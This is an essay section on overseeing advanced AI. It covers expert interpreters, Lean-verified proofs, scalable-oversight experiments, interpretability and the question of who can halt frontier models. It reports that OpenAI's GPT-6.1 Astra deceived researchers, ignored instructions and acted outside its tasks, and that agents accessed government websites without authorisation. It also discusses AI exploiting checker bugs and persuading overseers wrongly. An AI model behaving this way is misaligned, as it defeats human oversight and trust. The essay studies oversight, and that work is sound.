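Critics fear that expert interpreters would become a priesthood, a small group that rules by claiming to understand something the public can't. *Genesis*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, gives a related warning, quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, that people may go back to a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" if nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning.

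*AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism* (2026), a personal essay, directs the objection at AI companies, above all Anthropic. It accepts that these companies sincerely believe AI is dangerous, but argues that this belief can easily lead them to conclude that they should stay at the forefront while others slow down, and that they should decide who may use the technology. It adds that the companies are harder to prove wrong when less is known about the risks.

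People already trust many experts whom they can't check personally, such as doctors, but an AI interpreter's claims about a model are much harder to confirm. A patient can often tell whether a treatment worked, and another doctor can repeat the test. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, researchers still largely can't verify claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when anyone can download the model. People would therefore have to place a good deal of trust in an interpreter who looked inside a system and declared it safe.

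The Roman college had this problem too. Pesce admires its rules, including the requirement for Senate approval, but those rules also kept the books secret. One ancient historian recorded that a custodian who revealed their contents was sewn into a sack and drowned. A senator who suspected the college of inventing a convenient prophecy could not check the books.

### Rivals, records and rotation

The essay proposes competition between institutions with different models and values, so that one can expose another's mistakes. In the grid case, the city could hire its own engineer. If the two engineers disagreed, the council would know that the plan wasn't ready, even if it couldn't tell which engineer was right.

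Competition works badly if a company can choose its own interpreter. Suppose each interpreter approves one bad plan in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that could ask five interpreters and use whichever answer it liked would have a 67 per cent chance of getting a bad plan approved. The same risk applies to external algorithmists whom companies hire. It would be safer if the regulator picked the second interpreter and the plan needed both approvals. The essay goes further and claims that priesthoods cause stagnation while builders make the breakthroughs, but it gives little evidence for this. Competition can also tempt companies to skip checks.

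Published reasons would let outsiders see how an interpreter reached a conclusion. They should separate the AI's output from the interpreter's own judgment, which experts don't always do. In recent Korean Go broadcasts, the program's estimate of who is winning was on screen about 98 per cent of the time, but on the main channel only 2.63 per cent of the commentators' sentences mentioned the AI or its figures. Commentators sometimes say that a move the AI recommends looks good without mentioning the AI, so viewers can't tell whose opinion they are hearing. Kwak notes that this may be a broadcasting habit, since nobody needs to describe a graph viewers can already see. The ambiguity does little harm in Go, but a council that heard the engineer say "the battery will last" would need to know whether she had checked that herself.

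Pesce suggests keeping a public record of what the AI said, how the interpreters read it, what people did, what happened and where any failure occurred. The record would cover every consultation, and an independent person would judge the results against standards for success set in advance. People could then learn which interpreters to trust without following the technical details.

An interpreter's record would reveal bad approvals more reliably than bad vetoes. If an engineer approves a plan for a power grid and the lights go out, the record shows her mistake. If she vetoes a good plan, it is never carried out, so nobody finds out that it would have worked. An interpreter who vetoed nearly everything could therefore have an excellent record. Simulations and safe, small trials of some rejected plans would help reveal mistaken vetoes. Some reasons for decisions would have to stay confidential,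 because a public list of a grid's weak points would help an attacker, but another engineer with clearance could still check those reasons.

Rotating interpreters, rather than appointing them for life like the Roman officials, would stop them from turning their post into a permanent source of power. It would also make it harder for them to grow too close to the company they check. But an engineer who needs two years to learn a particular grid and leaves after four spends half her term learning it. Staggered terms would at least ensure that an experienced colleague was always there.

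Separating the power to explain from the power to decide addresses the fear of a priesthood more directly. Rivelli's elected bodies would separate them, as the Roman Senate did. The engineer could tell the council what each plan would do and stop a plan in an emergency, but she couldn't decide how much risk the city should accept.

If explaining is separated from deciding, the explainer still needs real access and people still need to make the decision. The finance workers in *From Tool to Agent* also explained decisions they hadn't made, but the AI made those decisions and the workers apologised for it. Someone who only explains can still influence the decision. If the engineer tells the council about the danger of a blackout but not the €120 million in savings, the council will probably vote as she wishes. The council could ask an engineer chosen by a consumer group for a second explanation,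 but if both engineers used the same AI to analyse the plan, they might leave out the same thing.

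## Can people understand systems that know more than they do?

Expert interpreters are useful only for answers they can judge, and AI already produces some answers that no expert had found. People can still oversee such answers, because they can often check something they could not have worked out themselves. But overseers have three separate tasks: checking that an answer is right, understanding why it is right, and judging whether it was worth pursuing.

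Suppose a city asks an AI system for a new bus timetable. A short program can check that no bus is in two places at once and that every driver gets a break. A transport planner also needs to understand why so many buses pass the hospital at two o'clock. If it is because the nurses change shifts then, the timetable will need revising when the hospital changes its hours. Even after the timetable has been checked and fully explained, someone still has to judge whether cutting the average wait by two minutes is worth losing a night bus that carries eleven people.

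### A proof that computers checked

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take 197 days.

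Computers needed about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests that the proof had passed by 21 November:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the way Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, states the Riemann hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the library's statement, and not a similar but easier one.
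- Several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the argument.

Such care is necessary because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI system might exploit such a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the release, explains that "checked in Lean" is real evidence, but that people should run certain tests before relying on AI-written code.

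AI also wrote some of the checking programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator de Moura, explains that Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote one called con-leche and proved that it is consistent. Lean's official checker then confirmed Claude's proof. So confidence in the Riemann result comes from programs of different origins agreeing with each other, and from people having read the short statement the programs checked, rather than from anyone having read the 17 million lines.

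On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a much shorter version, again written with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checking programs accepted the compact edition after five hours.

### What mathematicians can't yet explain

Understanding has come more slowly. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge wrote, "I can't produce anything readable anyway," and released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language, so mathematicians had to start from the code.

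Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements in the traditional language of number theory, but doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen. Computers have checked the whole proof, so the gaps are only in the guide, and they show how far an expert could follow the argument by then.

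That was two days after the release, and Landymore's article appeared only six days later, so its title is premature. Mathematicians may well understand the proof in a year, but a delay of even a few weeks could matter to an overseer. City officials who had to act on an answer in the meantime would know that it was right but not why, so they wouldn't know what else followed from it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute won't pay for a proof that only a computer has checked. Its rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

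People usually have to judge whether a question is worth answering, but mathematicians had wanted this answer for 167 years. In July, Fortune (2026) reported the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that understanding fundamentally means knowing what to ask. On that view, people who let AI choose the questions as well as answer them would lose an understanding that no proof checker can replace.

Computer checking also has a narrow range. It worked here because experts could state the Riemann hypothesis precisely before anyone had proved it. Even in mathematics, much AI work comes without such a check. Only about 45 per cent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 included any Lean code. According to Xena, three papers without Lean code had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error.

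In the bus timetable, "a fair service for the suburbs" is hard to state formally, unlike the rule about drivers' breaks. The council could define fair service as a bus at least every 30 minutes, and a program could check a timetable against that definition. But a timetable could meet the definition without being fair, for example if the buses all left just before the trains arrived.

### Amplified oversight

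Where no program can check an answer, researchers have tried using AI to help people judge it, which they call amplified or scalable oversight. Misjudging answers is especially serious in training, because developers often train AI on people's judgements. If people can't tell good answers from ones that merely look good, training may reward the wrong ones.

One version of the method works like this:

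1. An AI system produces an answer.
2. Another AI system, the rater, judges the answer and estimates how likely its own verdict is to be right.
3. If the rater is confident enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise the answer goes to a person.
4. An AI assistant helps that person, for example by finding evidence, pointing out possible flaws or breaking the question into smaller ones.
5. The developers use all the verdicts together to train, test or monitor the original system.

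This can beat the AI rater alone only if people and the AI make different mistakes and the AI's confidence is a fairly reliable guide to which of them is right.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this version at Google DeepMind. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini model had written and that careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, then took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence.

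The AI alone was correct on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at checking facts. These people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent when a majority vote decided each sentence.

The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Letting people decide those sentences produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

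The researchers then compared nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. When participants saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing them only the search results and quotations worked better. This raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, without lowering it on those the AI had got wrong. In a larger round with this kind of help, people and AI together reached 91.3 per cent accuracy.

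Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. When the researchers later tested the same pool of people without giving them any help, people and AI together reached 90.3 per cent. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation therefore can't assume that a method that helps its reviewers now will still help them a few months later.

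The experiment also can't show what happens when a system knows more than anyone who might check it. The researchers could score the verdicts only because careful people had already labelled which sentences were accurate. If nobody could have labelled them, nobody would know whether the extra help had improved the verdicts or just made everyone agree.

### A smaller gain on harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a wider range of questions, including ones about graduate-level science, long reading passages and transcripts in which one person might be deceiving another. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered the same questions.

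GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9 per cent of questions correctly, and adding people raised this to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on about 8.9 per cent of questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 77.8 per cent. The actual method found almost none of those questions, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

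Help from the AI had a similar weakness. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers improved their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 per cent. But they improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly on the questions the AI got wrong, which are the ones where an overseer is needed.

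Breaking questions into smaller ones raised people's accuracy on the long reading passages by 25 percentage points, but it didn't help them detect deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, which drew attention away from whether the AI was acting deceptively. Dishonesty may be visible only when the parts are considered together. A bus planner who checks each route separately could miss that every route favours the same shopping centre.

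The participants weren't experts, and experts might have caught more of the mistakes. But today's best models are much better than GPT-5-mini, so even experts have fewer mistakes to catch.

### When the explanation is too convincing

An overseer who can't check an answer may ask the system to explain it, but this is risky if the system is good at persuading people even when it is wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

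Suppose the bus system proposes 100 changes, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Without explanations, the planner accepts 70 of the good changes and 3 of the bad ones. With a persuasive explanation for each change, she accepts 85 good ones and 7 bad ones. She now makes 88 correct decisions instead of 77, but she also lets through more than twice as many bad changes. If one of them strands people at night, the overall improvement will do little to make up for it.

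This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on people's approval may have learned to give explanations that people approve of.

Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading an engineer to approve a faulty plan, because the engineer can check some of the claims. The donation result is most worrying when overseers can't check them. But in the fact-checking experiment, people had access to the whole web and still relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict together.

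The same experiment suggests that giving overseers the evidence without the conclusion is a partial remedy. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. Another idea is debate, where AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. When the DeepMind participants saw two such arguments side by side, the AI's mistakes no longer misled them, but they did no better than people without help. That was a single exchange with no rebuttals, so it provides little evidence about longer debates.

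### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, which can help overseers avoid relying on a system's descriptions of itself. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, researchers have already used it to trace errors to mislabelled training examples and to change particular facts or behaviours in a model without fully retraining it. Anthropic also examined Claude's internal activity as part of a safety audit.

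Such methods are most useful to an overseer for testing a specific suspicion. A researcher might find that the bus model has an internal signal for hospitals, and that suppressing it removes the extra buses at two o'clock. The planner would then have good reason to think the hospital explains those buses. She still wouldn't know whether the model had allowed for school holidays, and she couldn't learn from its internals whether the night bus should go.

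Much of the research uses small models and simple tasks, such as predicting a single word, so its results may not carry over to systems that write long plans. Most methods also need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private for their most powerful models, so an outside overseer would have to get that access from the company. Instructions or extra training often work better than these methods for changing a model's behaviour.

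The results can also be hard to use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives the example of finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", from which a developer can't tell what to fix. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features of the scan, and a map of the pixels that influenced the model doesn't necessarily show that. Somebody has to translate the findings into terms that developers and radiologists can use, and an expert interpreter would be a natural choice.

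### What four grandmasters learned from a machine

The closest test of whether people can learn what a stronger system knows comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human and learned without studying human games. They tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

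When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers recorded its internal activity along the preferred continuation (z⁺) and along worse ones (z⁻). They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that told them apart:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

The condition requires the pattern described by v to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, makes most of those numbers zero, which keeps the pattern simple. The researchers treated each such pattern as a possible chess concept.

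To find the patterns that were useful for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions showing a pattern, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also discarded about a quarter of the rest because those patterns didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5, and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

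In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. It then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later for a long-term advantage. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses, but the combination was new to the grandmaster.

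Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the lessons may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

The result is also hard to apply to oversight, because the study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. It therefore measured how well people learned to agree with the machine, but an overseer must also recognise when the machine is wrong. The researchers could have tested this by including positions where AlphaZero makes a mistake and checking whether the lessons made the grandmasters more or less likely to notice.

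The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without any description in words. The researchers admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player could therefore learn to use a concept without being able to explain it. An expert interpreter who learned in this way might give a city council good advice but would have trouble giving reasons for it.

### What ants could ask of humans

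These experiments involve questions that people can at least pose. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks what would happen if AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Such a system would probably have options that no human has thought of. Nobody can give an example of one, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and faithfully do as they are told.

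A fungus is killing the ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand it. Many colonies die. In another story, the humans may only give information. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection to them.

Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. If they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, they may breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the nests. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. In the last story, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they knew what humans know. It decides to send some ants away in spaceships at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics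 would no longer be much like an ant.

In the stories, human overseers who approve only what they understand will turn down the antifungal, but if they also approve things they don't understand, they can't tell the antifungal from the anteater farm.

The best reply is that people can learn in ways ants can't, because they have language and writing, can work on a problem for generations, and can get help from AI. Conitzer finds this reply more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. But he doesn't think anyone can be confident that people can understand everything important. He points out that after a century, physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.

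That example also supports the reply, because engineers use quantum mechanics every day without an intuitive grasp of it, and they understand it well enough to predict what a device will do. The chess study and the shortened Riemann proof offer some support too, since people learned something from a stronger player, and AI cut a proof by more than 99 per cent in five days. But people had invented the game and stated the problem, so neither case shows that they could evaluate an option for which they had no concepts at all.

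The dilemma also doesn't arise with every powerful AI. Conitzer thinks many researchers have in mind systems that are far better than people at some things but not everything. People could understand much of what such a system proposed. Some people might also accept the restrictions in the ant stories to stay in charge, provided they admitted that they might be giving up the equivalent of an antifungal.

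### Separate checks with a shared weakness

Because overseers are fallible, Laux proposed relying on several institutions, such as courts, auditors and elections. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that these checks could all fail together if an AI system far more capable than people held public authority.

Rost compares overseeing AI systems that know more than people do with overseeing a central bank. Few citizens can follow the bank's reasoning, but a legislature can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders, and replace them. A weakness in one of these checks needn't affect the others. The checks work because legislators and their economists understand enough to judge the bank's performance for themselves.

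Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and protection against arbitrary power all depend on someone being able to evaluate the system's decisions independently. If no one could understand the system's reasoning, citizens couldn't tell whether its justifications were acceptable, a legislature couldn't evaluate the answers it demanded, and a court hearing a complaint couldn't tell whether the system had acted arbitrarily.

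Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes, as with two people checking the same biometric match. If every institution misses a harmful decision because nobody can follow the reasoning behind it, another institution with the same limitation will miss it too.

Rost distinguishes opaque systems from incomprehensible ones. The COMPAS scores that judges receive are opaque because the software's maker kept its workings secret, and disclosure would solve that. People couldn't understand an incomprehensible system even if they could see all of it. Anyone can download all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so it isn't opaque, but access alone explains very little of it. It probably isn't incomprehensible in Rost's sense either, given how quickly people and AI have been making it shorter and clearer.

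An obvious objection is that AI was bound to fail Rost's standards because they were designed for human government. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that AI's failures reveal an assumption political theorists never had to state, namely that the people in charge think roughly like everyone else.

A better objection is that some checks don't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. Bus passengers know how long they waited without understanding the timetable. If the city's own staff record waiting times, the city can find out that the timetable has failed even if nobody knows why. Rost accepts that this could work and suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can assess the results. But a very capable system might influence the measurements. Measurements can also look good after they stop reflecting what people care about,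 as the number of anteaters killed would have with the anteater farms, and the system might be the only one able to tell.

Results are most useful as a check when they arrive soon, people can measure them independently, and a bad result does limited harm. A bus timetable meets all three conditions, but a plan to alter the climate meets none, since its results might take decades to appear and be impossible to undo.

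Rost also suggests having several AI systems with different goals check one another. This helped with the Riemann proof, where a bug in one checking program was unlikely to appear in all the others. But those programs all tested the same precise statement. When AI systems judge a plan without such a statement, they may share blind spots with the system they are checking, as Xu and colleagues warn. In the grid company's case, a second AI working from the same files would probably also have missed the half-empty battery.

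## Who should have the power to stop the most capable systems?

A company's safety staff are usually the first to learn that its newest AI system is dangerous, so they need the power to stop it immediately. They shouldn't make the final decision, because their employer profits from the system. Someone outside the company must be able to stop the system when the staff won't, and to decide whether it stays stopped. But most outsiders see only what the company shows them, and few can order the company to do anything.

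A company can stop a system by halting its training, keeping the finished model from customers, or switching off copies that are already running. Keeping a model from customers doesn't prevent the company's own staff from using it, which matters because companies now use AI to build the next AI. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | Who appoints it | What could corrupt it |
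|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | Nearly everything, including unreleased models | Training or a release, if managers agree | The company | Pay, promotion and fear of falling behind rivals |
| Company board | Mostly what managers report | Any company decision, if necessary by replacing the chief executive | Shareholders, founders or a trust | Financial interests and loyalty to managers |
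| Independent auditor | Whatever its agreement with the company covers | Usually nothing directly | Usually the company | The wish to keep its access |
| Government testing institute | Models that companies share or the law lets it test | Nothing, unless a regulator acts on its findings | The government | Political pressure and dependence on companies' goodwill |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Mainly sales and use in its own territory | The government or legislature | Lobbying, political orders and job offers from industry |
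| International body | What member states let it inspect | Usually nothing unless states enforce its findings | Member states | Pressure from its most powerful members |
| Citizens' assembly | The evidence its organisers present | Nothing directly, unless a law gives its decision force | A random draw | A slanted question or choice of experts |

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it was holding the model back because of its researchers' concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

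Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays further details from *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. It was also supposed to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which was then less than a month old. An agent that gets around obstacles is more useful, but some of those obstacles are deliberate limits.

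A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models, just after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. Accounts differ on whether the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or dropped it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

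The case is good evidence that a company can stop its own model because of behaviour no customer has seen, but weaker evidence that safety staff can stop one against their managers' wishes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so management had its own reasons to agree. A harder test would come if a rival were taking OpenAI's customers and the chief executive wanted to launch. It would then matter whether the company had set the passing standard before evaluating the model, and whether the chief executive could dismiss the person who applied it.

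### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who will control the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company.

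A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold another special share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose, so the founders would win even if every public shareholder voted against them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains two limits on this power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split in the public's votes. The share also disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their company for 90 days.

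The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but it also prevents investors from making the founders take fewer. The trust is supposed to check the founders instead, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

A right to choose most of the directors may also give less power than it seems to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, describes the board a few weeks before the filing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its four had been empty since May. If its three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie.

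The trust would also be slow to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has to notify it before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust's main power is over who sits on the board. To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to hear about the danger, then persuade or replace their directors, who would have to overrule the chief executive. This could take days, by which time millions of people might be using the model.

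The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees could hire AI specialists, but those specialists would need access to the company's unreleased models. loops also complained in early October that the trust's founding agreement wasn't public, which meant outsiders had to guess how someone might dissolve the trust.

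### Auditors who can look but not tell

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has had unusually good access to Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

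That is a reasonable safety concern, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it, so readers know where the gaps are. But they can't check the reasoning, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second auditor who could read the same material in confidence would help more than a longer public report.

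Good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much AI research AI systems do on their own and how well people oversee the company's agents. They could notice a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, but their listed duties don't include stopping one, and a company can usually withdraw access it has given auditors voluntarily.

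A law could fix both problems by requiring an auditor's approval before release and letting a regulator choose the auditor. If the company chose, it could keep asking auditors until one approved, as it could with expert interpreters.

### Regulators, inspectors and citizens

Regulators have legal powers that auditors lack. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. These powers could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but they wouldn't stop an American company from training the model in Texas and using it there for its own research.

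Governments also have their own interests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points out that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. A regulator may therefore have to stop a model that the defence ministry is waiting for. Judges, fixed terms of office and published reasons for decisions can protect the regulator, but these safeguards work best where governments already obey their courts.

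An international body could deal with companies that move to the most lenient country. Some researchers want one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and report violations. But the agency can't force a government to stop, and its approach is harder to apply to software that someone can copy in minutes. Inspectors could more easily watch the large data centres where companies train the most capable models. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a consensus rule would let any major AI power block such a body or strip it of its authority.

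Citizens' assemblies are the least familiar candidate. The essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* recommends them for basic questions, such as what counts as harm and which limits no company may lift. Its main example is Ireland, where 99 randomly chosen citizens began considering the country's abortion law in 2016. They recommended a change, which about two thirds of voters approved in a referendum. The essay credits the fair selection and open process for the public's acceptance, but voters might have supported the change anyway.

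The Irish assembly had months to answer a question that most people could understand. An assembly could decide beforehand what kinds of behaviour should trigger a shutdown, provided someone other than the AI companies chose the experts it heard. It would be too slow to decide whether to shut down a model that is already copying files.

### A ceiling on capability

Some proposals would stop every company at an agreed level of capability, before anyone has found a particular danger. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after companies had shown that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on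 how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The measure they suggest comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose earlier proposal Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ each time, then over N tokens:

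perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Raising that chance to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, which is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when the logarithm falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for such a limit, because safety tests can look only for abilities that someone has thought of, while a limit on general capability could stop companies before an unforeseen one appears. Pachocki would keep the limit until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

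Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that companies must not let AI improve itself repeatedly without human oversight, and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he has three objections to using loss as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, to teach it skills such as programming. Loss measures only the first stage, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.
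- Companies could easily manipulate it.
- It would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model in the stage that the limit doesn't cover.

The scores may not even be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, and the terms −ln pᵢ add up to 90 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 150 tokens and the second into 180, their average losses are 0.6 and 0.5. Under a limit of 0.55, only the second company would have to stop. Measuring the loss per character would remove this distortion, but Kaplan's objections would still apply.

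Another option is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use more for safety, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. A limit on single training runs might miss a lot, because Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most recent progress and that most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Westover and Sheffield's limit could also cover the experiments that lead to better algorithms. It would be difficult to separate capability research from safety research, because companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than the reverse.

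A better measure wouldn't settle who decides that the safeguards are good enough to raise the limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit that rises only after proof of safety can still stop a company for years, so this is too harsh, but it would be fair if each company judged its own proof. Companies may also wait for one another to slow down. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

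### Whose instructions does the model follow?

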